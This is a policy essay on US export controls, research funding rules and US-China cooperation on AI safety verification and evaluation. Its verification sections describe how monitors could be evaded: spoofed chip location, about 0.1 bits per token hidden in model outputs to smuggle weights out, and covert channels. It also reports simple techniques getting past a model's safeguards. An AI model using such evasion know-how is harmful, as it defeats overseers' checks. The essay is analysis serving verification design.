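The controls can also affect members of the same laboratory differently. A Chinese doctoral student in Pittsburgh can normally run experiments on the university's chips, because using a chip is different from receiving the technology to make it. The student may need a licence to see a chip company's confidential design data, and perhaps to handle a closed model's weights. Under the June letter, a British colleague would have faced the same restriction on Fable as the Chinese student. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. A university that followed this advice would have to ask for passports or immigration papers before giving users accounts, and decide in advance who would take over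 an experiment if some researchers suddenly lost access.

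## What research the controls leave free

An American researcher can still send a good deal to China without a licence, because the Export Administration Regulations exclude published material, the results of fundamental research, and some technology that people share when writing technical standards. Anything that meets the conditions for these exclusions is not "subject to" the regulations, so even the Entity List does not restrict it. Narrower exemptions for software vulnerabilities and cyber incidents lift only particular controls.

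### Published papers, code and weights

The rule that exempts a published paper on testing methods also covers software. Evaluation code is normally no longer subject to the regulations once a team posts it on a public website and lets anyone pass it on. Published weights should get the same treatment whether they count as "technology" or "software", because the rule applies to both. Even the short-lived 2025 control on model weights did not cover open-weight models. An American scientist can therefore send a Chinese colleague a copy of an open-weight model. If the scientist retrains the model first, the rule does not cover the new weights until someone publishes them.

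Under the eCFR text, the team may also send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to other researchers doing fundamental research, or to the organisers of an open conference, if it intends the material to become public once accepted.

The rule doesn't apply when access is selective, because the material must be available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A developer that vets each applicant, or bars users in China, has probably not published its weights in this sense. The rule is less clear when anyone may download the weights but the licence forbids passing on copies. Standards bodies raised a similar problem about their copyrighted documents. BIS replied in the Federal Register (2024) that fees and membership don't matter if any interested person can pay and join, but it left the wording on dissemination unchanged. A licence that lets users pass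 on copies would avoid this uncertainty.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that this rule gave Anthropic "a plausible out" in June 2026 because it covers widely disseminated software. The argument seems weak for a closed model like Fable 5, because the many people who could use it could not obtain a copy.

### Fundamental research

Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Under the rule reproduced in BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the export controls exclude what such research produces if the researchers intend to publish it. The exclusion applies even if no journal accepts the paper, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. It is useful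 mainly because it covers unfinished work, so a Chinese doctoral student in Pittsburgh can see the team's code and early results months before the paper appears.

Suppose an AI company gives the Pittsburgh team an unreleased model and asks it to look for dangerous behaviour. The exclusion then depends on the contract:

- The company may review the draft solely to remove confidential information that it supplied. It may also delay the paper temporarily to protect a patent. The six-month delay in the science agreement's annex would probably qualify.
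- If the company can block an embarrassing result, the team is not free to publish. Its results stay subject to the regulations until that restriction ends.
- The exclusion never covers the model itself, because it applies to what comes out of the research and not to what the company supplied for it.

A university that agrees to keep Chinese students off a project as a precaution may lose the fundamental research exclusion. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its staff that the exclusion applies only to projects with no citizenship-based limits on who may join. Without the exclusion, the university may have to check what its other foreign students can see.

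Universities also give advice stricter than the regulation. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns that the exclusion does not cover controlled equipment, research outside the United States, or collaboration with listed organisations. It is right about equipment, because the exclusion applies only to technology and software, but the exclusion does not limit where the research takes place or who the partners are. The guide also covers the separate rules on arms exports, which limit their version of the exclusion to American institutions, and this may explain part of the difference. Compliance offices have good reason to be careful, but a researcher who is turned down should ask which rule the office is applying.

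### A Cold War rule and its erosion

In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by the National Academy of Sciences on whether the United States should control scientific information. The panel, led by former Cornell president Dale Corson, found that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to this, according to a later White House summary (1985). The panel also saw no practical way to restrict scientific communication with foreigners without disrupting it among Americans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*.

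The panel left a "gray area" of research that was sensitive but not secret. That December, the government ordered a review to write a policy for protecting such work (White House, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, 1982). The resulting policy, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), was much more permissive than this aim suggests. President Reagan signed it on 21 September 1985. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded fundamental research, officials were to classify it. When the White House (1985) announced the directive six days later, it cited widespread concern that efforts to keep technology from adversaries could restrain open science.

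The argument is still persuasive because a clear line between secret and open work helps scientists know which rules apply to them, and few of the known thefts by China came through open publication. But the directive also warned that a larger problem might develop as government, universities and industry worked more closely together. AI research can involve all three, since a university may use federal money to study a company's unreleased model.

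From the start, the directive left Congress free to restrict unclassified fundamental research by law. It bans restrictions on such research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", as quoted in UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to research contracts. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article from the time, found a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Harold Relyea, who wrote a book on the subject, thought the directive reflected Corson's report imperfectly.

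In May 2010 the Defense Department told its branches to respect NSDD-189. Since then, Congress and the agencies have weakened the policy mainly by attaching conditions to research money. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* notes that these conditions generally apply to basic and applied research that scientists would typically publish. That is largely the work the policy was meant to leave unrestricted.

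The defence act for 2025 went further. It bars Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with organisations on a Pentagon watch list, according to the AAU, an association of research universities. The act for 2026 extended the requirements. In January 2026 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, also barred fundamental research grants to companies on its list of Chinese military companies. A university could therefore lose its Pentagon grants over a joint paper, even though these rules don't make the paper an export.

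### Technology for technical standards

BIS added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Huawei took part in the bodies that write standards for mobile networks, so American engineers risked making an illegal export whenever they explained a technical proposal at a meeting. Six days later, a temporary licence let them keep working on 5G standards with Huawei.

A rule in June 2020 replaced that licence, but it covered only Huawei and its affiliates. Other listed companies attended the same meetings, so American companies stopped sharing information, and standards bodies came to see the United States as a poor place to meet. In September 2022, BIS extended the permission to organisations listed under the main Entity List provision, but not to the more than 400 it had added under other provisions since June 2020. One standards participant expected its lawyers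 to keep it out of any meeting that a listed party might attend.

In July 2024 BIS removed qualifying standards work from the regulations altogether. It concluded that losing American influence over standards was a far greater danger than releasing some low-level technology. The Federal Register notice sets two conditions:

1. The technology or software must be EAR99, or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or belong to certain kinds of cryptography.
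2. The work must be for a published standard, or for one that the participants intend to publish.

A "standard" is any document that sets out rules, guidelines or technical characteristics for products or related processes, for common and repeated use. Checking whether a product meets a standard also counts. An agreed procedure for testing AI models and reporting their scores could well qualify, and a listed Chinese laboratory could then help write it. The exemption would not cover advanced chip designs, which fail the first condition. It also would not clearly cover a general discussion of AI risks at a standards meeting, because the information has to serve the development or use of a standard.

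### Vulnerabilities and cyber incidents

Part of the control list covers tools for breaking into computers and the knowledge needed to develop "intrusion software". Without an exception, a researcher who warned a foreign company about a flaw in its product might need a licence to explain how an attack worked. BIS therefore wrote exceptions into entry 4E001, which controls this knowledge. One, for "vulnerability disclosure", covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Another, for "cyber incident response", covers exchanging necessary information about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it.

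Both exceptions depend on the purpose and the recipient. An American laboratory may explain a flaw to the Chinese company that can repair it, but it can't use the exceptions to send the attack method to a university that only wants to learn about it. The exceptions cover technical knowledge but not controlled attack software. They also exempt the exchange from only one entry in the regulations, so sharing the knowledge with a listed company may still require a licence.

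That last gap could hurt Americans too. In comments on the 2022 standards rule, one organisation told BIS that it had lost access to time-sensitive information about cyber incidents because of the restrictions. Another warned that companies on the Entity List, many of them large, might withhold information about vulnerabilities they found. BIS acknowledged the concern, but its 2024 rule solved the problem only for standards work.

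Many AI incident reports would not need these exceptions. A report that a model lied to its testers contains no intrusion technology, and an unlisted Chinese institute could probably receive it as ordinary EAR99 information. The exceptions matter more when the incident involves hacking, such as when a model finds a new way into a widely used program.

### Six transfers

Suppose the Pittsburgh university develops a way of testing AI models and wants to work on it with a civilian university in Shanghai that isn't on any US restricted list. The test code contains no encryption or hacking tools.

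| Transfer | Likely result | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh publishes the test method | No licence, whoever reads it | Very little |
| Pittsburgh sends unpublished test code to Shanghai | No licence | Whether the university has undisclosed military work |
| Pittsburgh sends the same code to a listed laboratory | Licence if the code will stay private; probably none if the team will publish it | Whether the university's lawyers will accept the second answer |
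| A researcher in Beijing queries a closed US model | Probably no export, but the company may refuse access | Whether BIS will keep its current view |
| A Chinese student in Pittsburgh handles unpublished weights | Probably no licence | How BIS classifies the weights |
| Shanghai rents computing in Singapore for the project | Lawful on a small scale, if an operator agrees | How the operator must count its Chinese customers |

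If the team plans to release its unpublished code, the fundamental research exclusion should allow it to send the code to Shanghai. If it wants to keep the test questions secret, the code is subject to the regulations, but it is most likely EAR99 and can usually go to an unlisted Chinese university without a licence.

Secrecy is a much bigger problem with the listed laboratory, because sending it even EAR99 items may require a licence. The standards rule may offer a way round this, since it requires a published standard but does not require participants to publish everything they share while applying it. Pittsburgh could argue that the secret questions check models against a published testing standard. That argument fits the rule's text, but BIS developed the rule after problems in telecoms, so a careful lawyer would ask BIS for an opinion first.

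The legal position of the researcher in Beijing depends on BIS's old opinions that remote use of software is not an export. An evaluation would need a separate check if it required the company to send its own software to Beijing or drew controlled weapons information out of the model. The company's own ban on Chinese users is likely to stop the project before export controls would.

The student's case depends on where the weights came from. If the Pittsburgh team trained the model and will publish it, the fundamental research exclusion should cover the weights. If a company supplied them, the exclusion does not apply. The deemed export rule might, but BIS has not settled whether weights count as technology or are more like object code. Even if the rule applies, the weights probably need no licence, because the control list no longer names them and they would be classed as EAR99. This is a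 reasonable reading of the list, but the university would have no ruling to show an investigator.

Whether the Singapore rental is allowed depends on how much computing the data centre already supplies to Chinese companies. Buying foreign-made servers would not exempt the operator. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule still applies to covered American chips built into a foreign product.

### Money and political cover

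A university may still lose its funding over a transfer that needs no licence. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American university research, moved from approving work with restricted organisations case by case to banning it, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. The ban also covers those organisations' employees. The foundation has since dropped some of its most controversial proposals for grant rules. Research groups still fear that the proposed limits on foreign partnerships would discourage useful work, according to McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*.

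The Pentagon went beyond individual grants in August, when it ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties and end any "problematic" ones or risk losing funding. Harvard and MIT were reportedly among them (Jeyaretnam 2026, *What to Know About the Pentagon’s Crackdown on Universities’ Foreign Research Ties*). By October, universities were cutting ties to comply (Peck 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). A dean who receives such an order has little reason to defend a small AI safety project, even if the project is clearly legal.

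More checks may follow. The White House's August strategy for national security science calls for automated vetting of research proposals, continuous monitoring of the projects that agencies fund, and protections that don't slow research down, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). Automated vetting will be cheap to run, but a program that flags every Chinese co-author would create work for universities even when nothing is wrong.

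Private money avoids some of these conditions, which gives independent non-profit groups an advantage. It helps universities less, because the 2025 defence act makes a university's Pentagon funding depend on whom it works with. Even if a donor paid for an entire project with a watch-listed institute, the project could still put the engineering department's Pentagon grants at risk.

### What a sudden letter could stop

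An is-informed letter from the Commerce Department can also suddenly restrict a transfer that the rules now allow. The department does not publish these letters, according to Just Security, so a research team might learn of one only when a company cuts off its access. Of the six transfers, the query from Beijing and the company-supplied weights are most at risk. A letter could in principle cover private test code too, but officials have much less reason to restrict it.

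Published work is safer because it is not subject to the regulations, and only items that are subject to them can require a licence. Unpublished results of fundamental research should have the same protection as long as the team remains free to publish. Officials could still ask the team to hold a paper back, and if the team agreed to a restriction on publication, the results would lose that protection until the restriction ended.

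Timing matters most for a developer that plans to release a model's weights. Until the developer posts them, the government could stop their release to foreigners by letter. Afterwards, it could still pressure the developer over its next model, but it could not retrieve copies already downloaded in China.

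## What an exchange gives away, and the case for verification research

A legal transfer can still help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues tried to identify which safety research carries the least risk of this. They rated research on verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations against the four concerns they had identified. Verification research looks for technical ways to check claims about an AI system or the computing behind it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared software and computing.

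| | Advances the whole field | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

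Protocols give away the least because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification also gives away little because it confirms a claim that someone has already made, and the parties can decide beforehand what a check will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members could fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

Verification still carries some risk. Inspectors in a data centre might learn what hardware it contains and where its weaknesses are, and a partner might build a back door into a checking device to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

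Protocols have a political problem because countries use standards to favour their own companies. The paper gives Chinese examples but describes them as exceptions. Protocols also can't show whether the other side is following them, which is a good reason to study verification as well.

### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are the authors' judgement, based on published research and historical examples. They ran no experiment and describe no scoring procedure. They say that their four areas are not a complete list (interpretability is missing, for example) and that they did not study the benefits of cooperation. Each row covers very different projects. Evaluations, for example, include tests for biased text and tests for help with biological weapons, though the authors consider the second far more sensitive. The framework is therefore more useful for choosing a project within an area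 than for ranking the areas.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that safety research also tends to be useful for other things. A method that makes an AI agent stick to its instructions makes it safer, but also more useful to a company or an army. Bucknall and colleagues respond by favouring work that attests to known facts. This works well for most verification research, although even there, software that makes a model's computations exactly repeatable also helps engineers find bugs. Their approach doesn't help with training methods that make models safer, which may be the most valuable thing the two countries could share.

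An exchange that looks equal may benefit one side more. If an American laboratory already has its own version of a technique and a Chinese laboratory doesn't, publishing the technique helps only the Chinese one. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that American and Chinese interests diverge mainly over such relative gains and the distribution of power. The framework has a column for this risk, but what to enter there depends on who is behind in the particular subject, and that can change within months. Verification research carries less of this risk because learning to locate a chip doesn't help anyone build a better model.

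A verified agreement could still favour one side. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while preventing their enforcement, so AI rules would probably hurt the United States more. This is a serious argument against a deal that relies on trust, but a much weaker one against research into checks that don't require trust, especially since the research commits neither country to a deal.

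Refusing to share also carries risks, which the table does not show. Castro (2025) points out in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* that a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon endangers everyone, wherever its developer is. Refusal may also make later cooperation harder. RAND found that a history of engagement helped the United States share nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, while the lack of such a history impeded sharing with China, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing.

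Some analysts want to keep the exchange small. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that officials swap technical best practices and leave export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", which Sheehan calls modest and pragmatic. Both approaches would give away little, but neither would let Washington or Beijing confirm what the other was doing.

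### What there is to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. An inspector must check that a country has accurately declared its uses of computing, and that it has no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

**Where are the chips?** An inspector can visit them, or the chips can help to prove their own location.

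**How much computing did a training run use?** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests locating the chips, ruling out sites too small for a large run and monitoring the rest. Baker and colleagues would also compare the declared work with a total estimated from instruments such as power meters. An inspector could check the declared work by rerunning parts of it from saved intermediate states, but large training systems rarely produce the same numbers twice. *OVIG* (2026), a proposed method for auditing training, therefore allows differences up to a limit set by experiment. Cryptographic proofs would be more exact, but they still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

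**Which model was tested?** A company could give evaluators a safer model than the one it sells. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which the company records fingerprints of the model's internal states as it runs. The client later picks a few layers, and a secure chip reruns them to check whether the results match the fingerprints. This takes far less computation than rerunning the whole model, but both sides must trust the chip.

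Researchers disagree about how much detail is necessary. A limit on the size of training runs might need only totals. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft written for a possible US-China agreement, argues that totals reveal too little about secret development or forbidden uses, and calls for a record of every piece of work a model does. Such a record would support many more kinds of agreement, but it would also be far more intrusive, and governments may well refuse it.

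### Locating a chip by the speed of its replies

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a method that could be ready in about a year:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key and updates its built-in software.
2. Trusted "landmark" servers at known locations send the chip a challenge over the internet.
3. The chip uses its key to sign a reply, which proves its identity.
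4. The server measures the time between challenge and reply.
5. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's position.

The method works because a signal cannot travel faster than light. If a reply takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip is at most *vt*/2 away. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in mainland China.

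A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or its owner may have sent the signal by a longer route. Owners can also make a distant chip seem closer. If the system relies on typical internet delays, which reflect indirect routes, an owner with a fast private line can reply sooner than the system expects for that distance. Someone who extracts a chip's key could have another machine answer for it, and someone who takes over a landmark server could falsify the measurements.

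The method also can't detect chips in a warehouse or on a ship. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend combining it with inspections, although cheaters can fool inspectors too. In a 2026 case, American prosecutors alleged that smugglers had sent real servers to China and replaced them with dummies bearing the manufacturer's labels.

Cost is not a major obstacle to location verification. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own. But no one can tell from a chip's location what it is computing.

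### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would monitor the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The device would rely on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Any change to the data almost certainly changes its hash, but the hash doesn't reveal the data.

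1. Guards and sensors ensure that all traffic passes through the device.
2. The device removes places where the operator could hide messages. It overwrites spare fields in each packet of data with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither can choose the result.
3. The device computes hashes of the traffic and sends them to the inspecting country. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal, so the operator can check that nothing but hashes leaves the site.
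4. The operator stores the original data.
5. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and checks it without showing the data to the inspectors.

Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of that last step to other researchers, but they show that inspectors would need to check very little. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the probability that *k* random checks catch at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching the operator, however much traffic there is.

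The largest known leak is through the model's answers. Because reruns don't match exactly, inspectors have to allow small differences, and an operator could use these to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. A site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer.

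Exactly repeatable computation would close most of this leak. Cankaya and colleagues cite software that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2026 for this purpose, which supposedly slows a leading model very little. DeepSeek has already helped with a Western verification scheme by publishing its code, without any joint project.

Other gaps would remain. An operator could encode about 1,000 bits a day in fake hardware failures, which is far too little to carry a model but enough for a short result. Radio signals, power lines and heat could also carry messages out, and the device can't detect a secret data centre elsewhere. Nobody has built the device yet. A software simulation of it handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion.

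Even a system that works would produce false alarms. According to the working draft, a mismatch could come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. The two countries would have to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches, because the agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every one as cheating and would deter nobody if they accepted every excuse.

Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think data-centre checks could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. But Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes a field in its infancy, short of people, money and working demonstrations. These shortages make even a modest joint project more valuable, and Western and Chinese academics at an unofficial dialogue have already named verification as a possible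 subject for one.

### How Americans and Soviets measured each other's tests

American and Soviet scientists worked on a similar problem in the 1980s. The two countries had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified the treaty, and the United States suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the limit. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. According to the council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the main purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban.

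By mid-July, scientists from the University of California, San Diego, had installed about a dozen seismic devices near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). The stations followed the specifications for a planned civilian earthquake network, so installing them did not give the Soviets secret American equipment. In September 1987 the partners set off three large chemical explosions to find out how sensitive the stations were and how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock.

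The Soviet side protected its weapons data by having the stations switched off during its nuclear tests. The scientists could still learn about the ground, and the same explosion produces stronger signals in some kinds of rock than in others. Anyone estimating the size of a Soviet test from abroad needed to account for this.

The governments went further in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Americans took a system called CORRTEX to Kazakhstan. They lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed the cable, so they could estimate the size of the explosion without the Soviets disclosing the bomb's design. The two countries ratified the treaty in 1990 with new verification procedures.

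Amramina and Pilipenko, who wrote a Russian history of the 1986 project, credit it with showing that the accusations against Moscow were mistaken and with restarting stalled talks. Van der Vink and Paine also find that the negotiations of 1982 to 1990 changed attitudes to Soviet compliance. Relations between the two governments were improving anyway, so it is hard to say how much the scientists contributed, but their stations were running two years before the official experiment.

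AI is harder to monitor than nuclear testing. A large explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but a training run produces no comparable signal, so inspectors need equipment at the data centre or in the chips. Measurements can also reveal more than the host expects, as the rock samples from China's test site did. Opponents of an agreement could also exploit technical doubts. According to van der Vink and Paine, opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring as a fatal flaw, and methods for monitoring AI have had far less testing.

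### A check that could also enforce export controls

A system that locates chips for a safety agreement can also show the US government which chips smugglers have taken to China. Avellar and Grunewald see this as an advantage because officials could test the technology on export controls before using it for an international agreement, but a Chinese official would see it as a surveillance system designed by the other side.

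Recent American legislation makes this suspicion reasonable. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia also announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to run software that can track processors for US government audits.

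The semiconductor industry's association had called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

China may also fear that a chip which reports its location could be made to shut down. Foster earlier told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could restrict themselves in places under export controls. The Chip Security Act is milder. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft avoided mandatory kill switches and left the options of slowing chips down or collecting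 data from them to a later study. This is unlikely to reassure Beijing much, since a later law could add these measures.

Assurances from Nvidia would not persuade China to trust the company's chips either. The working draft assumes that neither government will trust a chip made by the other side, or trust a commercial supplier to resist its own government. The United States would have the same problem with Chinese-made chips.

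Devices outside the chips avoid much of this difficulty. Each country could build and inspect its own parts of a traffic monitor, and the monitor has no connection that could switch a chip off. Baker and colleagues write that engineers could fit some external devices to existing hardware. Inspectors who entered a Chinese data centre might still notice smuggled chips, so Beijing would probably want limits on what they could report. But Washington would find it hard to promise to ignore evidence that someone had broken American law.

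IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the official US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. The talks can do this without negotiating export controls only if they focus on external devices, or on chips that both sides agree are in China legally.

### A joint prototype under the four questions

Suppose the universities in Pittsburgh and Shanghai want to build a small traffic monitor. Cankaya and colleagues think a basic demonstration would need only one server running a model, one monitoring device and one server to check the results.

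Very little export-controlled technology needs to cross the border. The teams can publish the design and use an open-weight model. Some programmable chips need a licence to go to China, so each team can buy its own parts. A lawyer should check the code that generates keys and hashes, because the exemption for published software excludes some encryption. A joint project on location checks inside Nvidia's chips would be much harder, because it could require confidential design data that a Chinese partner cannot receive without a licence.

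Anyone can read a published design, so the choice of partner matters mainly for unpublished work. This complicates testing, because a monitor is convincing only if skilled attackers have failed to defeat it, and many of the best attackers work for armies and intelligence agencies. The universities could avoid bringing such people into the project by publishing the monitor's design and inviting anyone to attack it.

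*Does it raise the rival's capability or expose a weakness?* The monitor would not improve either country's models, but research on hidden messages could teach thieves how to get a model out of a real data centre. The teams should test attacks on their own equipment and keep the layout and security of any working data centre out of the project.

*Will both governments permit the work, and keep permitting it?* The American team probably needs no export licence if it publishes its work, but it could lose federal money if its partner is on a restricted list. If the tests found a flaw in, say, an American network card, China's rule on undisclosed software flaws would bar the Shanghai team from telling the Pittsburgh team until the flaw was public. The teams could avoid this problem by building separate prototypes to the same published design and sharing only results that each is free to publish.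 Either team could then continue alone if a government stopped the other.

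## Joint work on evaluation methods

A traffic monitor might show that a laboratory ran the model it declared, but finding out whether that model could help someone attack a power grid requires evaluating it. Bucknall and colleagues judged evaluations harder for rivals to work on together than verification or protocols. But some parts of an evaluation are much more sensitive than others.

### The parts of an evaluation

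To find out whether a model could help criminals break into computer networks, for example, evaluators describe the harm, choose tasks that represent it, and try to draw out the model's full ability, a step known as elicitation. They then score the results, compare the score with a threshold for concern, and write a report.

| Part | What the two sides could share | What would be dangerous to share |
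|---|---|---|
| Harm of concern | A broad description, such as AI-aided attacks on hospitals | Detailed attack plans, weak points in real systems |
| Tasks | Harmless stand-ins, sample questions, how the authors built the set | Questions and answers that teach dangerous skills |
| Elicitation | Number of attempts, computing limits, hours of effort | Prompts and tools that strengthen dangerous abilities |
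| Scoring | Scoring guides for harmless tasks, statistical methods | A model's correct answers to dangerous questions |
| Threshold | Broad risk levels and how a developer responds to each | Secret intelligence used to set the level |
| Report | Overall scores, margins of error, settings, limitations | Working jailbreaks, weaknesses nobody has fixed |

This division draws on advice for evaluators in general. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information about biological tests into three tiers. Under these tiers, evaluators can publish research questions and results on public benchmarks, should show full threat models only to trusted experts, and should keep specific weaknesses and private datasets private. An American company is unlikely to count a Chinese institute among its trusted experts, so most of what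 it could send to China is information it could publish anyway.

Elicitation techniques are the hardest to classify. Many of the forum's experts wanted evaluators to publish them, but the forum reached no consensus and put the details in the second group. Without some of those details, a score is hard to interpret. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it used a prompt from the developer that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without the prompt, the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Sharing a prompt like that harms no one, but sharing a tool that helps a model write working attacks could.

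Joint work on scoring looks safer, though differences in scoring can also make results hard to compare. Evaluators often use a second AI model to grade answers, and two countries using different grading models may score the same answer differently. The countries could exchange a few hundred harmless answers that people have already graded and check how often each model's grades match the human ones.

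Each side would learn something from knowing the threshold at which the other considers a model too risky to release, but a developer that knows the exact threshold can adjust its model to score just below it.

### How American and allied institutes test Chinese models

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. It published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September and has since tested models from Moonshot AI and Z.ai. *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, from dig.watch, reports on a test from spring 2026.

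For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never saw the questions. CAISI first reproduced two of the results that Z.ai had published, to make sure that its own setup was not holding the model back. A selection of its scores, with standard errors, shows how much the gap with American models depends on the test:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Best US model tested |
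|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (public) | Turn known software flaws into attacks | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fix reported problems in real software | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (public) | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |

Two weeks later CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of Moonshot's model, before its weights were due to be released. They gave the model access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.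 It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a success shows only that the model can attack small, poorly protected systems.

The joint report also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's report earlier that month gave it 21.4%. The difference is small and may come from settings or from how the institutes counted partial successes. Still, if two closely allied institutes can publish different figures for the same model on the same benchmark, American and Chinese institutes should expect larger discrepancies.

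More groups tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The company released it on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. Anthropic followed with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test.

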